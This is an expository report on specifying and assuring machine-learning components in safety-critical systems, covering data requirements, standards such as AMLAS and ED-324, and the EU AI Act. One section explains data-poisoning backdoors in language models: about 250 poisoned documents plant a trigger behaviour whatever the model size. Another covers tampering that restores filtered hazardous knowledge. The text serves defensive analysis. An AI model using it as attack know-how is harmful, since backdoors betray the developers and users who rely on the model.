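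A data requirement can also provide a check during operation. Heyn and colleagues suggest that if the requirement sets a minimum brightness for training images, a monitor can measure the brightness of incoming images and raise an alarm when it falls below that minimum. The alarm means that the training data offer little reason to trust the model on that image, though the model may still be right.

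Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot guarantee that a model meets its safety requirements. Good data make such a model possible, but the developers still have to test the one they train. For the final check, Hawkins and colleagues want a separate team to collect verification data and hide them from the developers. This team looks for realistic conditions in which the model might fail, including combinations that are rare in normal driving, such as ice, rain and fog with a vehicle approaching on the wrong side of the road.

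### What a list of conditions leaves out

The number of such combinations grows quickly with each added factor. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. With 100 images of each, the developers would need almost 1.7 million images. Another factor with five values would raise that to 8.4 million.

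Even a data set that covered every combination of factors would cover only the factors that somebody had listed. The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Its developers could have collected images of bears and dogs of every size, at every distance and in every light without breaking the link between snow and bears, as long as most of the bears stood in snow. The classifier would then do well on any test set collected in the same way but fail on images of bears without snow.

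A network learns whatever features reduce its errors on the training task, even if they do not belong to the object. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The National Academies describe deep networks as "lazy" because a classifier learns only features that are sufficient to separate the classes in its training data. If snow is sufficient to separate bears from the other classes, the network may learn little about a bear's shape.

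The same could happen with pedestrians. In a hypothetical dataset, 95 percent of the pedestrians are near a zebra crossing, and the network learns to use the stripes as a cue. It detects 98 percent of pedestrians near crossings and 70 percent of those elsewhere. A test set from the same dataset gives a detection rate of 96.6 percent, but on a road without crossings the detector misses three pedestrians in ten. The dataset might still meet all four requirements in the table above.

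Developers who suspect that a pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings can add a requirement that crossings appear equally often in training images with and without pedestrians. They can also test the detector on empty crossings and on people far from any crossing. Both remedies depend on someone thinking of crossings. Street images contain many other background features that might happen to accompany pedestrians, such as shop windows, bus stops or the shade of the pavement.

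Gaps in training data may also cause a monitor for unfamiliar inputs to fail. The National Academies explain that such a monitor compares the network's internal representation of a new object with those of known objects. If the network never learned to represent the feature that makes the object new, the monitor cannot detect the difference. Developers currently make training data as diverse as possible, but this does not guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter. Checking the data against a list of conditions can therefore reveal gaps, but it is weak evidence that none remain.

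### Poisoned training data

A shortcut arises by accident, but an attacker can create a similar link on purpose by adding examples to the training data, an attack called data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger almost never occurs by chance, so a backdoor has practically no effect on a failure rate measured under the operational profile.

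Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. By this measure, large models seemed safer, because the same percentage of a larger dataset means many more poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents when the dataset is larger.

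The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in all, using three random seeds for each configuration. They measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 indicated noticeable damage.

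The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not weaken the effect.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. The poisoned models still behaved normally without the trigger.

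These results make a minimum percentage of clean data a misleading security requirement. Suppose a developer requires 99.999 percent of training tokens to be clean. The following calculation uses 1,680 tokens, the average length of the poisoned documents in the study.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
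| Poisoned documents that the requirement still allows | 71 | 1,548 |

A requirement that limits poisoned documents to a fixed percentage of the training data would keep their number in the small model's data below 100, the number at which the attack failed. For the large model, the same percentage would allow six times the number at which the attack succeeded. A developer who kept this limit while building larger models would gradually lose the protection without violating the requirement.

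A limit on the number of poisoned documents would fit the evidence better, but nobody knows a safe number. In the experiments, the threshold for one simple behaviour was between 100 and 250 documents, and another behaviour may need fewer or more. Developers would also struggle to check such a limit. If the largest dataset had 260 million documents and 250 were poisoned, a random sample of one million would contain about one poisoned document on average, and a reviewer would still have to recognise it.

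Percentages remain useful for other purposes. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how corrupted text affects a model's general quality instead of a planted behaviour. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately follows

$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the corrupted share of the training tokens, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. General quality therefore depends on the share of bad data, so developers can sensibly set a percentage limit for it. They need a separate requirement for backdoors.

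In their 2025 study, Souly and colleagues planted only simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, by an amount that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data.

Later work has partly closed this gap. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters survived a full series of clean training stages that turned the models into agents operating a computer by text commands. The largest of these models is less than a third the size of the largest in the 2025 study, so the two results together do not show that a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model would persist.

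### Recording where data come from

Developers cannot inspect every document, so they may rely on provenance, a record of where each item came from and what has happened to it since. Provenance also helps with safety. Hawkins and colleagues require a log of the decisions made in collecting, processing and augmenting the data. Developers who reuse an existing dataset should explain why it suits the new purpose, and those who use a simulator should record its settings. If a detector later fails on wet roads, engineers can use these records to check whether all its training images of wet roads came from the same simulator.

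For security, a provenance requirement could oblige developers to record the source, date and digital fingerprint of every training document. The fingerprint shows whether the document has changed since it was collected. If a source later turns out to be compromised, developers can find everything that came from it and retrain the model without that material.

A record of a document's source does not show whether the document was already poisoned when the developers collected it. Even a reputable source does not guarantee clean text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text taken from Wikipedia. Complete records are also difficult to keep for language models, because their training text comes from a huge number of sources. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* describes both the quality and the provenance of such collections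 as hard to audit.

### Filtering hazardous material

Developers can also remove material from the training data so that a model never learns a dangerous subject. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The developer cannot monitor how people use such a model, and users can train away its refusals.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological threats and measured it with questions about harmless proxy material. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a trained classifier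 to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 4.96 percent of them.

The filtered models fell to chance level on questions that required them to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably decline. The filter also removed many harmless documents, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that this may affect behaviour in ways that standard tests do not measure.

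The filtered models resisted further training on text about the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after initial training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of the subject either, but it quickly undid the safeguards in the other models.

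Models trained on filtered data still did well when the question included a passage with the answer. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood further training together with a supplied passage. An agent with a search tool can find such passages itself, so filtering the model's training data does not ensure that the agent is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little danger in this case, since a person could use the search tool directly.

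Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for dispositions. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no specialised knowledge to produce insults or comply with a harmful request. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. It suggests that a developer can meet a requirement about dangerous knowledge partly through filtering, but needs other measures against a tendency to take unauthorised actions.

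Research in 2026 gave mixed evidence on how far filtering can be trusted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual tokens from the training data did less damage to the models' abilities in related subjects, such as biology, than removing whole documents. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

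The factor of 7,000 does not measure how hard it is to restore the knowledge with targeted training. *DETER* (2026) reports that a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one on medical text after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles. Suppressing the subject during pretraining raised the number of tokens needed to about two million, or 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the models, subjects and measures differ, so the two results could both be correct.

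Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result more directly. They gave the same models a short course of further training and found that the filtered model's advantage depended on how the parameters were scaled, even though rescaling did not change either model's answers. After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model, when rescaled, learned more slowly than the filtered model did without rescaling. The experiments used only three random seeds and a small amount of further training, so they do not establish how the models compare over 10,000 steps. But they show that the amount of material removed cannot by itself guarantee how long a model will resist tampering.

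A developer could therefore set the requirement on the finished model, for example that its score must stay near chance after a specified amount of further training under several kinds of attack. Anyone with the model could test this, but as with robust accuracy, the result would be only an upper limit on the model's resistance. It would also depend on what attackers can obtain. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be a greater obstacle than computing power, and note that the proxy questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

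## Writing requirements for learned components into engineering standards

Engineering standards contain rules that a manufacturer and an assessor can both apply. A rule may prescribe a development process or set a numerical target for the finished component. It may also require a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Standards and guides for learned components combine these kinds of rules, and several leave the numerical target to the designers of the whole system.

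### Three forms of requirement

For the sign detector, a requirement of each form might read as follows.

| Form | Requirement | What it would catch | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribed process | Two people label each image independently, a third settles disagreements, and a separate team runs the final test at airports the developers have not seen | Careless labels, and test images that leaked into training | A carefully developed network that still misses too many signs |
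| Performance target | On recorded approaches that follow the operational profile, the component fails to confirm at most two signs in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence | Any frequent failure, whatever its cause | Failures in conditions absent from the recordings, and failures that wrong labels hide |
| Safety case | The developers argue, with evidence for each step, that the alert is acceptably safe for taxiing at the listed airports | A gap between evidence and claim, such as summer recordings for an alert in use all year | A hazard that nobody thought of, and a weak argument that reviewers accept |

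If annotators skip most signs with faded paint in both the training and test images, the component can ignore faded signs and still meet its numerical target. A second, independent annotator would probably expose the problem. If the labels are right but an unlucky random seed has produced a network that does badly when the lens is dirty, the process records would show no problem, and only a test with a dirty lens would reveal the fault.

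A safety case draws on both kinds of evidence. Engineers often present it in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. The developers of the sign alert might support their main claim with three smaller ones: the component confirms at least 9,998 signs in 10,000, the crew keep their own lookout, and the alert tells the crew when it is too dark for the alert to work. The first needs test results and a further claim that the recorded approaches resemble those at the listed airports. If all the recordings date from summer, a reviewer can see that this claim lacks evidence for winter. But the diagram doesn't show when a claim is missing, such as one about signs that are lit from inside.

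### AMLAS from the system to the deployed component

Developers using AMLAS, a method from Hawkins and colleagues, build a safety case for a learned component in six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for a car that detects stop signs with a camera.

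In the first stage, scoping, engineers work out what the system needs from the component. They begin with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which they might set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs along those miles gives the permitted probability of missing one sign. They then consider the camera's frame rate, the rule that combines the frames, and the braking distance. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

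- The component detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of a false detection is below 1 percent in each frame.
- The component places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

They do not publish the calculation behind these limits, and the limits' effect depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a false detection rate of 1 percent produces 18 false detections a minute. If the car stopped only after three consecutive detections, and the errors were independent, it would stop needlessly about once every nine hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign could cause false detections in many successive frames, so needless stops could be far more common.

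The first requirement is also ambiguous. A detector that found 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appeared, but never found the twentieth, could reach 95 percent over all frames, yet the car would drive past one stop sign in twenty.

In the second stage, engineers translate these requirements into measures that they can apply to the model. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. For a single class of object, this score is

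$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 P(r)\, dr$$

where $P(r)$ is the detector's precision when it finds a share $r$ of the signs, and 0 if it cannot find that many. A detector that finds 90 percent of signs without any false detections, and never finds the rest, scores exactly 0.90. It misses twice as many signs as the 95 percent requirement allows.

Paterson and colleagues expect developers to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the component's requirements. A threshold of 0.90 alone would fail this check. Separate limits on missed signs and false detections would be safer, and Hawkins and colleagues had already warned against relying on a single measure.

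Engineers must choose the model's numerical limits in this second stage, but the level of acceptable risk on which they base those limits comes from outside AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for it: the performance of an existing system, existing standards for safety-critical systems, and the judgement of experts, users and other stakeholders. Comparing a model with people can be inconclusive. In a study of retinal disease that Hawkins and colleagues describe, a model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times on the same cases. The specialists' results differed from each other, so the assessment of the model depends partly on which specialist it is compared with.

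Hawkins and colleagues add that society often leaves a person to interpret what level of risk is tolerable. A doctor, for example, can judge what reasonable care involves for each patient, but developers of a learned component have to set that level in advance and express it as a number.

Engineers can check the model's requirements by expert review or simulation. For the sign alert, they could feed the post-processing artificial detections that just meet the per-image limit, then count how many aircraft stop in time. Pai's limit of one missed image in ten could fail this check if the misses came in clusters.

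In the third stage, developers derive data requirements from the model's requirements and assemble separate datasets for development, internal tests and final verification. In the example, the images came from Germany but the car was meant for British roads, so the developers had to remove signs that Britain does not use. They also added synthetic images because heavy rain was too rare in the recordings.

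The stated ranges of weather, light, obstruction and damage allow up to 1,728 combinations. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector finds the sign in 95 percent of frames, testers need at least 59 independent frames without a miss. Doing this for every combination would take about 102,000 frames.

In the fourth stage, developers train many candidate models and record why they chose the architecture, learning method and final version. If several candidates meet every limit, the developers choose between a model that misses fewer signs and one that reports fewer nonexistent signs, so they have to know how the car reacts to each error.

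The fifth stage is verification by people independent of the developers. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it by adding artificial fog to images until the score drops below 0.90, which happens at a fog level of 0.5. This result helps only if engineers know how thick such fog would be on a road and whether the car will encounter thicker fog.

In the sixth stage, developers install the model in the system. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's parameters with less precision and may make its answers worse. The developers therefore repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also record their assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings, and monitor whether these still hold in use.

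The main strength of AMLAS is that an assessor can follow the argument from a test result back to the hazard. The assessor can also see who chose each number and why, but may still be unable to tell whether 95 percent is enough. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that how to define precise metrics for safety requirements remains an open question. They designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning that ends before deployment, and their work primarily concerns conventional models such as image classifiers, not large language models.

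### The number in other standards and guides

In its guide SCSC-153B, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) also leaves the required performance level to the system's designers. One of the guide's objectives for autonomous systems is to measure an algorithm's performance objectively, but the club regards the required level as "essentially, a system-level concern". Developers have to explain how they interpreted words such as "appropriate" in the objectives. The club also maps the objectives to the main headings of UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products.

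For aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly drafting a document that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes development objectives that are more demanding when a failure would have more serious effects. System-level requirements guide the model's performance, data quality and the development process.

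The committee calls its approach performance-based because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It also says that a deployed model, like other software, is either correct or incorrect. The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model stays within its permitted error rate. A sign detector that misses 8 percent of images would then be correct under a limit of 10 percent and incorrect under a limit of 5 percent.

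The draft covers only supervised models that have stopped learning, in functions up to development assurance level C. Aviation engineers assign level C to functions whose failure would be major, and levels B and A to those whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The sign alert would be in scope because its malfunction is minor. The draft excludes security, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report.

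An earlier draft received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot. The committee then planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls ED-324 the first international standard on best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

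European space engineers do have a suggested number. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends seeking an F1 score above 0.9 and discarding models below 0.8, while stressing that the acceptable level depends on the application. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A sign detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.82 has an F1 score of 0.901, so it passes the stricter threshold. But it misses 18 percent of signs in single images. Even if the misses were independent, the component would fail to confirm about 21 signs in 10,000 by the binomial formula, ten times the number allowed. The rule of thumb can help a team discard a poor model early, but it cannot replace a limit derived from the system.

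The general standards place the learned model within a wider safety design. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers three uses of AI. A learned model can be part of a safety function, as in the sign alert. Engineers can also use AI to develop a safety function. Finally, a learned model can control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, as when a fixed speed limiter restrains a learned steering system. In this last case, designers can assign much of the failure budget to the conventional safeguard, provided that it can prevent the harm without relying on the model.

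TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information, not requirements. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements for nearly the same three uses. The *Artificial intelligence* entry from DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part of TS 22440 as a project begun in February 2025, for use with existing functional safety standards. According to the British standards body BSI, the series also covers in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

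The main functional safety standard for cars is ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles (ISO, 2024), includes requirements for conformity and a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has been turning its machine-learning guidance into regulation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* reports that the agency published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024 and planned a third. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it expects to "maintain the current level of safety". The benchmark is therefore the safety of existing aviation, but engineers still have to translate it into an error rate for each learned component. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal,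 planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the specific rules of each branch of aviation.

| Document | Field | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety in general | Technical report, January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | Functional safety in general | Project begun at DIN in February 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Specification, 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Aviation | Guidance, March 2024 |
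| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Proposed rules, November 2025 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Aircraft and air traffic control | Draft in October 2026 |
| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A | Space | Handbook, first issue, November 2024 |
| SCSC-153B | Autonomous systems | Guidance, January 2022 |

### Process or performance

Supporters of process-based standards point out that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour by testing, so a standard that required this would be impossible to follow. A prescribed process can also remove a fault before it causes a failure. For example, a reviewer might notice in an afternoon that all the recordings of a sign detector come from one season, while a fleet might operate for months before the first snow exposes the gap.

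Reviewers can find out less about a learned component than about conventional software, because they cannot trace a network's parameters to requirements as they can trace lines of code. SAE International and EUROCAE identify this as a gap in current certification.

Test coverage is also much less informative for learned components. Aviation developers check that their tests exercise every statement and branch of a program. In a typical image network, a single test image may execute all of the code but reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. Researchers have proposed measuring which units become active instead, but the Safety Critical Systems Club cautions that such measures are not directly equivalent to coverage in conventional software.

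Supporters of performance targets conclude that a good process does not show that a model generalises. The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained are evidence for this, because an audit of the training process could not have identified which copies were good and which were bad.

Defenders of process can reply that the value of a measurement depends on the process that produced it. A result of no failures on 15,000 approaches means little if the developers used those approaches to choose the network, or if the annotators overlooked the faded signs. An assessor can't detect either problem from the result alone, and so has to examine how the team collected, labelled and protected the data.

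This reply justifies having process requirements alongside a target, but not dropping the target, because engineers have no agreed way to convert a completed list of process objectives into a failure rate. For the sign alert, a fleet can test within months whether the component meets the required rate. Engineers should therefore use the performance target to decide whether the component is acceptable, and the process requirements to keep the test valid.

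For a limit of $10^{-9}$, neither form provides convincing evidence about a learned component on its own. ARP6983 and ED-324 avoid this case by stopping at level C, and ECSS excludes the most critical category of space software. It also recommends a "safety cage", in which other parts of the system keep a learned function within safe limits. Excluding the hardest cases is reasonable, but it leaves manufacturers without an accepted way to give a learned component sole responsibility for preventing a catastrophe.

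### What a supplier has to tell an integrator

The company that builds a system (the integrator) often buys a model from the company that trained it (the supplier). Neither can complete the safety case alone, because the integrator knows the hazards, the crew and the airports, while the supplier knows the data and the training.

The integrator has to tell the supplier which errors matter and how often they may occur. A supplier who does not know that the alert needs six detections out of twelve images cannot know whether a miss rate of 10 percent is good enough. In return, an integrator of the sign detector would need at least the following:

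- The task and its limits, including the types of sign, distances, weather and light for which the supplier developed the network.
- The expected input, such as the camera's position, the image size and any pre-processing. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that even a common term like "speed" can mean different things to two organisations.
- Test results for each condition and for whole approaches, with the number of cases behind each result.
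- The sources of the training data and of any pre-trained network the supplier started from. The club wants the safety argument to address whether such a network could have introduced a backdoor.
- The number of candidate models and the data the supplier used to choose between them.
- The hardware, software library and numerical precision used in the tests.
- Known failures, and a unique identifier for the exact version tested.

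The supplier's results hold only under stated assumptions, and the integrator has to find out how often those assumptions are false. In an invented example, the component fails to confirm at most one sign in 10,000 when the lens is clean, and the lens is dirty on five taxi operations in 10,000. If the component could fail whenever the lens is dirty, the total could reach six in 10,000, three times the budget. The integrator could add a monitor that recognises at least 80 percent of dirty lenses and tells the crew that the alert is unavailable. At most two signs in 10,000 would then go unconfirmed without warning.

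An integrator can also run its own tests, but it needs to know what data the supplier used for training. Suppose the component fails on one approach in 10,000 at airports in its training data and on ten in 10,000 elsewhere. If 90 percent of the integrator's test approaches are at airports in the training data, the average is 1.9 failures in 10,000. That is just within the budget of two, but the rate at a new airport would be five times the budget.

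A supplier who wants to keep the images secret could give the integrator a list of the airports. This would be more useful than a digital fingerprint of each image, which only lets the integrator find exact copies. A photograph of the same sign taken a day later has a different fingerprint.

The supplier of a general-purpose language model usually cannot provide test results for the integrator's particular use. An airline that builds an agent to summarise maintenance reports has to use its own reports and tools to test how often the agent leaves out a defect. The supplier's general test scores may help the airline choose a model, but they do not measure this failure.

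### After an update

The evidence in a safety case applies to a particular model in a particular system. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage each time they update the component, and many changes also affect earlier stages. The table below applies the AMLAS structure to four changes in the sign alert.

| Change | What still holds | What engineers have to repeat |
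| --- | --- | --- |
| The same network runs on a new onboard computer | The requirements, the data and the training records | Verification tests and timing checks on the new computer |
| The developers retrain the network with more images | The system's requirements and the model's error limit | Data checks, model selection, verification and integration tests |
| The voting threshold rises from six detections to seven | The network's measured miss rate | The calculation of the per-image limit, and tests of the whole component |
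| The airline uses the alert at night for the first time | The record of how the developers trained the network | Hazard analysis and every later stage |

The third change shows that a model can stop meeting its requirement without being modified. The higher threshold lowers the limit on missed images to about 8 percent, so a network that misses 10 percent is no longer acceptable.

The Safety Critical Systems Club accepts that reusing test results from an earlier version can add some confidence, but expects that confidence to decline as versions accumulate. It suggests a minimum set of tests for every update to check that the new version has kept its critical properties.

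These tests should compare each version with the fixed requirement, not just with its predecessor. If each update raised the miss rate by half a percentage point, well within the 1.2-point tolerance Pai chose for his test, each new version would look practically as good as the last. But after five updates, the miss rate would have risen from 10 to 12.5 percent, above the 12.4 percent at which the alert uses up its budget.

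Using a system can also reveal that its original requirements were incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly classified tissue as cancerous but marked too little of it on the map shown to clinicians. The developers had not identified this hazard during design, so they had to go back to the hazard analysis. Retraining the network to improve its classification score would not have been enough.

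An integrator that runs the model on its own computers can control when an update takes effect. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could replace it overnight, leaving the integrator with evidence about a model no longer in use. A supply contract therefore needs to fix the version and require notice of any change. It should also require the supplier to keep the old version available until the integrator has tested the new one in its own system.

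## Writing model properties into law and policy

Like standards committees, lawmakers want safe systems, but a model is often easier to inspect than the system around it. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure but sets no numerical thresholds. For the largest general-purpose models, the Act and some US state laws base duties on the amount of computation used in training. Developers' safety frameworks base safeguards on what a model can do in tests.

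### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes two ways a system can be high-risk under the Act. The system can be a product or safety component covered by existing product law, such as the law on medical devices or machinery (Annex I), or it can have a listed use in a field such as employment, law enforcement or essential services (Annex III). Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency is on the Annex III list. The sign alert is not directly subject to the same articles, because the Act leaves most requirements for aircraft and cars to those industries' own rules.

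The classification depends on a system's purpose rather than a calculation of its risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not change a system's status. Call-ranking software therefore stays high-risk even if a dispatcher makes every final decision. A safety engineer, by contrast, would count the dispatcher as a safeguard and might allow the software more errors.

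The European Commission's *Article 10*, which includes the 2026 amendments, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the place and circumstances in which people will use the system. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must examine the data for biases and gaps and state their assumptions about what the data measure.

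These qualities resemble the ones in the AMLAS guidance, but Article 10 contains no numbers. If 6 percent of callers in a city speak a minority language and only 2 percent of the training calls are in that language, a developer cannot tell from the article whether the data is sufficiently representative. The vague wording at least lets developers collect extra examples of rare cases.

The European Commission's *Article 15* applies to the finished system and requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups, and must withstand attempts to manipulate it.

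The legal terms in the EU AI Act do not match the engineering ones. The Act's paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples and data poisoning, while its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act therefore treats what engineers call adversarial robustness as part of cybersecurity, and a provider who tests only with random noise has not addressed it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding article on general-purpose models.

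A declared accuracy level can also hide the errors that matter most. In an invented example, 4 percent of emergency calls are life-threatening. The software ranks half of them too low and wrongly ranks another 3 percent of all calls as urgent. These errors affect 5 percent of calls, so the provider can truthfully declare an accuracy of 95 percent.

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires providers to test a system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. For example, the provider of the call software could set a limit on the share of life-threatening calls that the software ranks too low. The provider chooses the limit, but an authority can challenge it later.

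The same articles apply to call ranking, exam marking and the screening of job applicants, so any single error rate would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. That is a good reason for the law not to set one, but without one a provider cannot tell from the law whether 95 percent accuracy is enough.

### The state of the harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are meant to reduce this uncertainty. European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that complies with a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities have to prove that it breaks the law. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

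According to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August. By October 2026, one standard was available, EN 18286 on quality management.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the draft of that standard had fallen short of the required approval and had drawn 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised version on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision listing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

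| Subject | Document | Status in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted and listed in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, sent for public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | In development as a separate part |
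| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | In development as a separate part |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the quality management standard as a practical framework for governing AI and demonstrating conformity. Quality management concerns how an organisation works, so a provider can follow the standard carefully and still not know how many life-threatening calls its software may rank too low.

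Accuracy and robustness seem to be among the subjects furthest from completion. In February, one draft covered both, as the second part of EN 18229. By July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, listed transparency as the second part. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for accuracy gives 4 August 2026 as its project's start date, and DIN gives the same date for robustness.

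The finished standards may still contain few numerical limits. The accuracy draft is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, so it can hardly set different error rates for emergency calls and exam marking. ETUC describes the dataset draft as defining metrics for representativeness and completeness. With such a metric, two assessors could agree that the share of minority-language calls in a dataset is a third of their share in use, but they would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

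That decision is more likely to be in the risk management draft, because it covers methods for judging whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk. For cybersecurity, StandICT.eu describes a draft with objective criteria for judging whether a security measure is adequate. Such criteria could matter more than a robustness score, because protection outside the model might count toward meeting them.

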